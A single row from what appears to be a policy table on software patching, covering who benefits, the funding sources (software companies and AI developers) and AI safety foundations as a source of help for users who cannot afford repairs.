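| Repair software and install patches | Software maintainers and their users | AI safety foundations, for users who cannot afford it | Cybersecurity budget | Software companies, with a share from AI developers |
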